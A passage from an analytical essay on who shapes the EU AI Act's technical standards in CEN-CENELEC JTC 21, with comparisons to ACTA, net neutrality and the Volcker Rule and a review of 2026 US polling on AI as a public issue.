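The two results could describe almost the same group of people and differ only in how they treat consultants. Of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted, 54 came from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 from outside these groups. Companies and consultancies together had 78 people, a majority. If seven of the 24 consultants had ticked a box marked "independent", the business side would have dropped to 71, and the other side would have had the majority, assuming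 it includes the 29. If all 24 had done so, companies would have had only 38 per cent.

Consultants are hard to classify because they needn't publicly declare who is paying them to attend. Some may be independent specialists who want to keep up with their field. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large firms also pay consultants to represent them on national bodies in countries where the firms have no office. Those consultants are not independent, even if they describe themselves that way on a form.

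Both methods have other weaknesses. A consultant who sells advice about the AI Act has good reason to advertise her seat on the committee, while a civil servant has little, so a LinkedIn search probably overrepresents consultants. This is an obvious source of bias, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one in who reported their membership. It also couldn't confirm every person's claim to be a member.

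The questionnaire reached more of the committee, but a quarter of the eligible people didn't answer. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps JTC 21 to produce, warns that the replies may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry, the non-industry share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38 to 63 per cent, depending on who the 49 missing people were.

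The Commission has also changed its description of who takes part. In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, it accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but pointed out that many more experts on fundamental rights were taking part than for other product safety laws (European Commission, 2025). By February 2026, it was citing the questionnaire as evidence that the other groups were in the majority. Either a change in membership or a change in how participants were classified could explain the difference.

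A list of JTC 21's members, their employers and, for consultants, their clients would mostly settle who writes the standards. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows only which national body appointed each expert.

### The case for industry's central role

An industry majority wouldn't by itself be evidence of capture. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the results. This is reasonable. A standard for keeping logs has to specify which events a system should record, and someone who has run such a system knows which records help to explain a failure. An impractical standard would also fail the public, since firms could ignore it and defend their own interpretation of the Act instead.

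Companies also want different things from a standard. A small firm that can't afford lawyers benefits from a clear standard with definite tests, while a multinational would like one that resembles its existing internal policies. More than half of the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified were European, and nearly a quarter worked for American companies. The group for small businesses chairs the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, which are among the most important.

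However, the argument from expertise covers only some of what the committee decides. An engineer can explain how to measure the difference between the software's error rates for men and women, and how much it would cost to reduce it, but she has no special knowledge of how large a difference the law should allow. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards bodies, but not in leaving them decisions about fundamental rights. In practice, as with the toy cylinder, technical details and decisions about rights are hard to separate.

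Public-interest groups take part in JTC 21, whereas they took no part in most of the American rules on toxic air. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and other organisations, such as the children's rights group 5Rights, also participate. Several of these participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts.

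EU money makes much of this possible. The Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents firms, gets the most, at €1.65 million. These sums cover every kind of product, from toys to machinery, so only part of the money pays for work on AI. The grants partly solve the problem Olson described.

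The money doesn't remove the disadvantage, though. Giorgi described gathering comments and attending meetings as a full-time job. A participant from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents, while some of the industry experts had worked on standards for twenty years. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that the groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

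### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

One dispute gives some idea of whose views prevail in JTC 21. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for keeping their products within the law. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and companies that followed it could save a lot of money if the EU accepted it as meeting this requirement.

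One expert who worked on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to do that. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the JTC 21 editor responsible for it.

The European Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable. The main problem was the meaning of "risk". In the Act it means risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas in the international standard it means risks to the organisation that uses the standard. If the hiring firm used the standard's meaning, it could treat unfair rejections as one business risk among others and weigh the cost of preventing them against lost profit. The Act requires the firm to protect applicants even when that is bad for business. Hallensleben gave as a second reason that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with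 an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products.

JTC 21 therefore began writing a separate standard, going through the international text line by line and keeping what fitted. This is good evidence that the largest firms don't always get their way, and that the Commission's review can affect the substance of a standard. It also shows how much an earlier document can shape a later one. Few companies or officials had objected to the international definition of risk until someone tried to use it to apply a law. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 at the time closely resembled international ones, and corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards for which Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor.

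The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large firms wanted the delay because those firms preferred to keep the work at international level, where fewer public-interest groups take part. The interviewees offered no direct proof, and a sincere disagreement about the definition of risk could easily have taken as long to resolve.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

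Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It argued that the Commission should treat the drafting of AI standards more like the work of its own expert groups, whose members must disclose their interests. It wanted the standards bodies to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and meeting minutes. It also wanted the Commission to do more to balance the interests represented.

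Anjinho opened an inquiry in September and sent the Commission thirteen questions. She observed that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also asked to inspect a list of members with their affiliations and the results of any reviews the Commission had carried out.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission described more supervision than its earlier answers had suggested. It said that a dozen officials had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together, and that its own specialists would also check the final versions. For earlier standards it had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has several people on JTC 21. If a finished standard isn't good enough, the Commission can refuse to cite it and consider writing its own "common specifications".

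It rejected nearly all of the complaint's demands for openness. It argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts because they are not yet law, and that publishing the preparatory papers would hurt the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright. It also argued that the rules for expert groups would not work for the committee, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. A company that sells AI systems has an obvious conflict, so the rule would exclude the people whose knowledge the committee needs.

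That is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but a poor one to disclosing them, because an expert can keep advising the committee after the public learns that she works for Google. Publishing meeting papers is a harder question, because participants may speak less freely and the standards bodies depend on selling documents. Publishing a membership list would cause less of either problem, although some experts might object on privacy grounds.

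Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In April 2026, she wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and tried to include more groups, but that important issues about transparency remained. The Court had ruled on finished standards and left open whether people might also have a right to see minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require more openness.

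Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

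The finding counts against the claim that the Commission handed AI rules to industry and failed to supervise the work. But the Ombudsman judges whether an EU institution has done its job properly, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit. She could therefore clear the Commission without deciding whether JTC 21 was balanced. Her suggestions also aren't binding, and the Commission can only pass them on to organisations that consider their procedures an internal matter.

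### Late standards and a later law

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. The main drafts were still at the following stages in February 2026, according to ETUC's newsletter.

| Subject of the draft | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
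| Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| Bias | Still in drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| Datasets | Still in drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| Quality management | Rejected in its first vote |

During the public enquiry, anyone may comment on a draft through a national body. The quality management draft, which was the furthest along, drew 1,288 comments. It then failed both voting requirements, because too few national members voted for it and those members represented too little of the population. The comments show that plenty of people were reading the draft, although most were probably specialists. The newsletter, one of the few regular public sources on JTC 21's work, had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

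CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, reported in the November issue of ETUC's newsletter, that moved unfinished work on the latest drafts to small groups of experts and allowed a standard to be published without the usual final vote. Each measure saves months by removing a point at which someone could object. Small drafting groups are also harder for underfunded organisations to join, and without the final vote, national bodies lose their second look at the text.

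The delay in the standards then delayed the law. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and companies complained that they couldn't prepare without standards. The Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support, as the December 2025 issue of ETUC's newsletter explains. Under a strict version of that rule, a private committee could have postponed an act of the European Parliament by failing to agree. The final amendment sets dates instead. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

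Because of the delay, these protections don't yet apply to an applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027. Delay is also a form of influence that can't be measured by counting committee members. A firm that disliked the Act gained at least sixteen months, whether or not it helped cause the delay. But firms that wanted to comply had a fair complaint too, since without standards each would have had to guess what regulators meant by an acceptable risk.

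The Commission had meanwhile begun to reconsider the whole system, and it proposed a reform in October 2026. In its consultation on the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting, it listed slow drafting and unbalanced participation among the main problems. Faster drafting could easily make participation more unbalanced. If drafting took only a year, a newcomer who needed nine months to get access to the documents would arrive after most of the decisions had been made.

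## When technical rules become public fights

Early in 2012, tens of thousands of Europeans protested against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on enforcing copyright and trademarks that was at least as hard to read as the average technical standard. The European Parliament rejected it that July. Such protests are rare, but they show that a technical rule can be defeated when the public gets involved partway through the process.

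### How a quiet question turns loud

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the losing side is usually the one that makes a dispute public. The winners want to keep it private, since newcomers could only upset the result. The losers try to widen the conflict because they may find allies among the newcomers. A consumer group that keeps losing in a standards committee will gain little by repeating its arguments to the same members, but it might gain support by calling a journalist. Businesses also take disputes public, as German banks did over capital requirements.

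Journalists tend to ignore such calls until something happens. A focusing event, such as a plane crash or a leaked email, helps the losers because the public hears about it at roughly the same time as officials and lobbyists. After a crash, these insiders have hours to prepare their account of the problem instead of the usual months.

The losers also have to turn the technical question into one people can answer without training, usually a moral one. Very few people have a view on how an internet provider should manage congested traffic, but nearly everybody has one on whether a cable company should decide which websites load quickly. That framing is fair enough, but it leaves out most of what a network traffic rule has to settle.

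Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard University have recently studied corporate scandals as focusing events. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, they argue that in a scandal everyone learns the same fact at once, and a hard issue becomes simple. In 2010 the investment bank Goldman Sachs gave a Senate committee two million emails, apparently expecting that nobody would read them all. Senator Carl Levin's staff did, and found employees discussing how much of a "shitty deal" they had sold to clients. Few viewers of the hearings understood the investment, but they didn't need to. According to Culpepper, Republican senators who had been blocking the financial reform that became the Dodd-Frank Act gave way within days, although they still disliked it.

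Culpepper and Lee also surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries and showed some of them real news stories about scandals. Those who read the stories were generally more likely to support regulating companies. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to raise support the most, but they raised it little more than a plain account of what the company had done. These results are about support for regulation, not how much attention the public pays to it.

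Some scandals fail to build broad public demand for regulation. When Americans read that Exxon's own scientists had accurately predicted global warming in the 1970s, Democrats wanted more climate regulation and Republicans didn't, and neither group ranked the issue any higher than before. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation and right-leaning ones blamed its founder's morals, so their audiences never united behind one demand. Lee concedes that the average effect across all scandals might be small. Lee and a coauthor looked for cases that show what is possible, and the successful ones also depended on "policy entrepreneurs", stubborn people who already had a reform to push.

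### A treaty that Parliament could only accept or refuse

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, set common rules for enforcing trademarks and copyright. The EU and ten other parties, including the United States and Japan, negotiated it in secret from 2008. Farrand (2015), in *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union*, reports that even legislatures knew little about the drafts, while IBM, Time Warner and some trade groups, as "cleared advisors", could read them.

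The public learned of the ACTA talks through a leak in May 2008 and mostly didn't care. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Democracy Needs Attention* describes its writer's years of trying to interest journalists and colleagues in Brussels, who found the subject too convoluted and remote. Farrand counted 25 stories about ACTA on BBC News and in two British newspapers up to December 2011, and another 39 between January and July 2012, roughly ten times the earlier monthly rate.

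An American protest helped turn ACTA into a public fight in Europe. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages to oppose the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have made internet providers block sites used for copyright infringement. Its sponsor postponed it two days later. Europeans had seen the blackout too, and that month the EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA. Protests began in Poland, where the communist government had once used copyright to censor, and 15,000 people marched in Krakow. On 11 February more than 25,000 protested in Germany. The protesters talked about free speech and secret negotiations, which are much easier to turn into slogans than border enforcement procedures.

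Dür and Mateo (2014) examined how a few citizen groups with little money beat ACTA, a treaty that business strongly supported. They found that the groups drew public attention to the treaty, which persuaded other groups to join, and this drew still more attention. *Public health advocacy strategies to influence policy agendas*, a later review, describes this process as an "attention cascade". An earlier version of the research, Dür and Mateo's *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, draws on 80 interviews with groups on both sides. It also reports that the campaign forced business associations to argue their case in public, which they were ill-prepared to do.

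Crowds alone were not enough. Crespy and Parks's *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* traces the campaign back to documents leaked in 2008. In early 2010, digital rights groups drew on their existing informal alliance with Green members of the European Parliament, who knew the treaty well by the time their colleagues' inboxes filled up. Parliament also had its own motive, since it had gained the power to veto trade agreements in 2009 and had never used it.

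The European Parliament (2012) reported "unprecedented direct lobbying" by citizens and a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world. Members rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

The protests didn't change the treaty's text, because Parliament could only accept or reject it. Negotiators had changed the text earlier, when most of the critics were academics and activists studying drafts. A draft from April 2010 would have extended criminal penalties to deliberate copying with no financial motive, but the final version required them only for commercial activity. Farrand doesn't prove that the critics caused this change, but they had been complaining about this sort of detail.

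Afterwards, EU copyright policy changed little. In May 2013 Parliament asked for strong intellectual property protection in trade talks with the United States. Farrand argues persuasively that campaigners had presented this one document as the threat, so its defeat ended the debate. In 2019 Parliament passed a new copyright directive despite large street protests in Germany and elsewhere.

### Twenty-two million comments

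Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In the United States it has depended largely on whether telecommunications law treats internet access as the same kind of service as a telephone line. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed rules that could have let providers charge websites for faster delivery. The comedian John Oliver explained the proposal on television and urged viewers to write in, and the FCC received nearly four million comments. President Obama backed stricter rules that November. In February 2015 the FCC adopted them, banning providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery.

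The rule's text changed as the commenters wanted. But Obama and several large web companies wanted the same change, and nobody can say how much the comments influenced the president.

In 2017 the FCC's new majority proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, and nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reports from an investigation by the New York Attorney General. Marketing firms hired by broadband companies to collect support for repeal supplied 8.5 million of the fakes. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) says the firms were paid more than $4 million and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The companies had ignored warning signs, however, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments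 on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million fake comments against repeal to a single college student in California.

Without the fakes, about four million comments remain. If the 2014 comments were mostly genuine, the FCC heard from a similar number of people both times but made opposite decisions. The obvious difference is that the agency's leadership had changed.

The fight then moved to courts and states. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but ruled that the FCC couldn't forbid states from passing their own rules. By then 39 states had taken some action, even if only a resolution (MultiState, 2019). The FCC voted to restore the federal rules in 2024, but another appeals court struck them down in January 2025 (Michigan Public, *Net neutrality is struck, ending a long battle to regulate ISPs*, 2025). Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*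 (2025) explains that the judges relied on a recent Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

California and Washington still have laws that largely mirror the 2015 rules, and Perkins Coie expects those laws to survive the ruling. They also influence how providers behave elsewhere. The rules that the commenters supported have therefore outlasted their repeal, but in state law rather than at the federal agency that received the comments.

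### A popular law with an unfinished definition

The Volcker Rule bars American banks from proprietary trading, or betting on markets with their own money, and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, promoted the idea after the 2008 financial crisis, but Obama's advisers at first resisted it as unworkable. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, recounts how it became law anyway. News of large bonuses at bailed-out firms enraged voters, and on 19 January 2010 the Democrats lost a safe Senate seat in Massachusetts. Obama endorsed the rule two days later.

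The public anger that put the rule into the bill had also won the seat for the Republican, Scott Brown. He held a decisive vote on the whole reform and used it to weaken the rule, reportedly to protect a Massachusetts firm. The exemption he secured let banks invest up to 3 per cent of their core capital in funds.

Congress defined proprietary trading partly as buying in order to sell "in the near term", but didn't say how long that was. It also allowed trades that serve customers or reduce risk, and five agencies had to decide which trades to allow. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of bonds from a client and sells them three weeks later at a profit. It may have been helping a client who needed cash or betting that the price would rise, and the records could look identical either way. Banks quickly closed their separate proprietary trading desks, but these had brought in only about 3 per cent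 of revenue, so the rule's effect depended mostly on how it treated trades like this one.

Before proposing anything, a council of regulators invited comments for thirty days and received about 8,000 letters. The council found that roughly 6,550 were essentially copies of one campaign letter, and it didn't publish them. Krawiec and three assistants read the remaining 1,450 or so and traced more than half to the same letter.

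| Sender | Letters | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens using a campaign's form letter | 7,316 | about 250 words |
| Citizens writing their own letter | 515 | 86 words |
| Public-interest, labour and research groups | 14 | 3,465 words |
| Financial firms and their associations | 60 | about 3,270 words |

*(From Krawiec's counts. The industry average combines four of her categories. Academics and members of Congress sent most of the remaining letters.)*

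The shortest letter was one word, "regulate", and the longest, from a securities industry association, had 19,500 words. Citizens called the bankers criminals and hogs. Krawiec found little sign in their letters that they knew or cared what proprietary trading was, and no guidance on how to define it. The 14 letters from organised groups were as thorough as the industry's, but the industry sent four times as many.

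The imbalance was much larger in meetings. The agencies' published logs show that financial firms, their associations and their lawyers made up about 93 per cent of the contacts on the Volcker Rule between July 2010 and October 2011. JPMorgan Chase alone appeared 27 times, while all the unions, public-interest groups, sponsoring senators and Volcker himself appeared 31 times in total. These figures count each organisation at a group meeting separately, which inflates the totals on both sides. They also make the public-interest side's access look better than it was, because nearly all its contacts were group meetings, while Goldman Sachs's chief executive met the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission without other firms present.

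Krawiec had expected some firms to argue for a strict rule. Hedge funds compete with banks' traders, for example, and pension funds might want protection from banks that bet against their own clients. But hedge funds wanted banks to keep investing in them, and pension funds hardly took part, so the public lacked the protection that rivalry within an industry sometimes provides.

A review in Jotwell places these results among the studies that find rulemaking biased towards regulated firms. The results show who had access, which is a good reason for suspicion, but Krawiec's study stops at the proposed rule and doesn't measure what industry won. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedging, and the scandal helped to make the final rule of December 2013 stricter on hedging than the banks had wanted. That rule also presumed that a position held for less than 60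 days was proprietary, but in 2019, under regulators appointed by a new president, the agencies dropped the presumption with little public fuss.

### Whether mass comments change rules

An American agency doesn't have to count comments as votes, so ten thousand copies of a letter carry little more legal weight than one. Krawiec cites two earlier studies that found similar letters in other rulemakings. John DeFigueiredo examined FCC filings from 1999 to 2004 and found that media ownership rules drew more filings than any other issue, and that these were largely identical. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar studied three rules from other agencies and found that individual commenters were often angry, confused the rule with the law behind it, and rarely proposed anything concrete.

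Those studies describe the letters, not what agencies did with them. The Yackees did examine influence on agencies and found that only business comments had an important effect, but they studied less prominent rules, few of which would have attracted a mass campaign. A proper test would compare how the final text changed for similar proposals with and without campaigns. It would also have to account for campaigners choosing rules they already have some hope of changing.

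Mass comments more plausibly work through politicians. An official learns almost nothing about the definition of trading from a form letter, but a senator may conclude from thousands of them that voters are watching. Business groups have less influence on rules that Congress is following. Fake comments make this signal unreliable. An official who knows that four in five comments are fake has good reason to ignore the total, including the comments from real people.

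Protesters can also learn the subject. Occupy the SEC, a working group of Occupy Wall Street, filed a detailed comment on the Volcker Rule's loopholes, as The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* reports. In Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker Rule Comment Letter*, members estimate that a slight majority of them worked or had worked in finance. Few protest movements can find that many people from the industry who are willing to do legal drafting without pay.

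### Blocking a measure and writing one

ACTA suggests that public attention helps more to stop a measure than to write one. This makes sense because people who dislike a treaty for different reasons can all demand its rejection, but they would have to agree with one another to draft a text. The Volcker letters fit this pattern, since thousands of people wanted a strong rule and almost none of them said what should be in it.

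But ACTA is a weak test, because Parliament could not amend it. Crespy and Parks compare it with the EU's Services Directive, where protesters also found allies in Parliament but members could amend the text. In 2006 members removed the provision that protesters hated most and passed the rest. Under that provision, firms working abroad would mainly have followed their home country's rules. Net neutrality fits the claim even less. Public attention came before stricter rules in 2015 but did not prevent their repeal in 2017.

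One counterexample is California's privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was gathering signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. State legislators saw that his measure would pass, so in 2018 they enacted their own law, which they could freely amend. Companies soon began trying to weaken it. Mactaggart then wrote a measure of more than 50 pages that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56 per cent of voters approved it in 2020.

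Few of those voters can have read 50 pages, so they supplied political pressure while Mactaggart wrote the text. This division of roles seems to fit the evidence better than a simple contrast between blocking and writing. The public can dictate a rule that fits in a sentence, such as a ban on paid fast lanes, but anything longer tends to come from whoever has a draft ready, and that may well be a company. Culpepper says that Amazon responded to California by writing a weaker privacy bill for Virginia, which a legislator copied and the state passed.

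### What survives when attention fades

Culpepper told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, that scandals are "temporary punctuations" in a long period of business dominance. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act as an example of what happens after a scandal. In 2018 Congress freed a group of mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from some of the act's requirements. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

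Fading attention is only part of the explanation. Congress relaxed Dodd-Frank, and regulators relaxed the Volcker Rule, after a change of president. The net neutrality repeal also followed a change of president, and it happened while millions of people were complaining about it. Business may regain influence because voters stop paying attention or because they elect someone who agrees with business, and we can't tell which from these cases. In either case, a rule is easy to reverse when it rests on one agency's reading of an old law, as net neutrality did.

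Some rules passed after public outrage have lasted for generations. Culpepper points out that about 200 bills to improve American food hygiene failed between 1880 and 1900. Then Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the Chicago meatpacking plants, and in 1906 Congress passed food laws enforced by an agency that later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Meatpackers stayed powerful but had to work within the rules. They also stood to gain from them, since European countries had been refusing American meat.

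Drug safety followed a similar pattern twice. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug works. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry for years, but his bill had been close to failure before the thalidomide news. The FDA worked out the details over the following decades, mostly with little public attention. Public outrage had led Congress to give the agency a demanding legal duty and permanent staff, so the standards could keep developing after the anger faded.

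In one aviation case, the technical number itself came from a disaster. A regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people. The victims' families lobbied Congress, which in 2010 raised the flying experience required of new airline co-pilots from 250 hours to 1,500, with some exceptions. Both pilots of the plane that crashed had flown more than 1,500 hours. Regional airlines have complained ever since the change that the rule makes pilots scarce. The families kept returning to Washington to defend it, and Congress left it in place when it renewed the aviation laws in 2024.

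## How much public attention AI gets, and which parts of it

In December 2025, 7 per cent of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on. The share rose to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI gained more than any other issue in the survey that year and reached the same level as crime and taxes. It remained behind the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (41 per cent).

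The rise is more informative than the level, because asking people to pick five issues from a list inflates the level for almost every issue. Some of the increase may be temporary, since ten of the fourteen points came between August and October, at the height of a congressional campaign in which candidates argued about data centres. A survey from a quieter month would better indicate how much of the increase will last.

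### Why the polls seem to disagree

Other American polls that autumn gave very different impressions of how much AI matters to people, mostly because their questions differed. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series uses an open question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters that covered 13 issues. In an exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), NBC asked voters how much AI and data centres had affected their vote for Congress.

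| Source | What people were asked for | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, autumn | The most important problem, in their own words | No separate category; 1% named advances in computers and technology |
| Gold, September | The issues they care about, from a list of 13 | Last |
| Navigator Research, October | Five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% |
| Gage, November | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote | 56% said a crucial or major one |

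The 56 per cent figure is the most striking, but it is the weakest evidence of salience. Voters could call any number of issues major factors, and many evidently chose several. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that even more voters cited other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. When a separate election poll made people choose a top issue, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it counted voters worried about their electricity bills as well as those worried about AI's danger to humanity.

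Gallup's 1 per cent, by contrast, probably understates concern about AI, since it leaves out anyone who cares about AI but named the government (26 per cent) or inflation (17 per cent) instead. A worker who expects a machine to replace her may also answer "jobs", which survey coders would put in another category.

The last place among 13 issues is more persuasive than it would usually be, because the poll's sponsor had good reason to hope for a higher ranking. The poll was paid for by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and one of the country's best-known advocates of AI regulation.

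Together, the polls suggest that AI was a second-rank but fast-rising issue in the United States at the end of 2026. They don't measure opinion in Europe, where JTC 21 is writing its standards for a different public.

### What people want, and how much it weighs with them

Americans have much firmer opinions on AI than its ranking suggests. Navigator Research found that 66 per cent want more regulation of it and 12 per cent want less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans want more, as do 57 per cent of people who say they love AI.

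In the survey, 66 per cent of Americans want more regulation of AI and only 21 per cent put AI in their top five priorities. So at least 45 per cent want more regulation without considering AI a top priority. They would probably be pleased if Congress passed a strict law, but few of them would vote against a member who blocked one.

Most of the autumn's other polls also measured opinion:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. In it, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.
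- A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters think the Trump administration and Congress don't take AI's risks seriously enough, as Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports.
- A Harris poll for a Harvard research centre found that 74 per cent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) has the figure).

In a Politico poll reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were divided on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. People who see a real chance of extinction may still worry about losing a race because they agree with alarming statements in surveys without thinking through what would follow. They may also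 expect a rival country to build the same technology anyway, in which case slowing down at home might not make them any safer.

Voters who care strongly about AI also have trouble acting on it. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters who care about abortion or taxes usually know which party to vote against, but many voters don't know this for AI. That makes it safer for both parties to ignore their concerns about it.

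### Which parts of AI people worry about

When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose concerns in a category labelled safety and security. The economy, including job losses and a stock market crash, was chosen by 35 per cent. The same share chose effects on society, such as fake content and students who fail to learn basic skills.

The safety group included scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Someone worried about voice-cloning scams and someone worried about losing control of a superhuman system would choose the same answer, although the two problems need very different rules. In the AP-NORC survey, eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government's AI policy, and just as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers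 show that both goals are popular, but not which one would change how people vote.

Some of the anxiety about AI seems to be about money. Among people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the American economy, 49 per cent were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who felt confident. The survey can't show which feeling came first, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI would naturally feel uneasy about their finances too.

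Public attention to AI has most clearly led to action over data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI systems. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate opposition in a typical town. But a CNN poll in September also found that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres locally (Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

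The theories of Downs and Olson help explain why people would organise against a data centre but not a testing standard. A data centre has an address and a developer, and residents can trace costs to it. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the election results to concern about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost the state almost $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who said rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools were also "giving billions to data centers". This argument is about public money, so it would apply almost as well to a subsidised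 car factory, and a voter could make it without any view on whether AI is safe.

None of the poll findings above concerns an AI safety standard, so they don't show how many people have thought about testing methods, capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which a developer must add protections) or which accidents a company should have to report. Probably few have, given how few parents follow toy standards.

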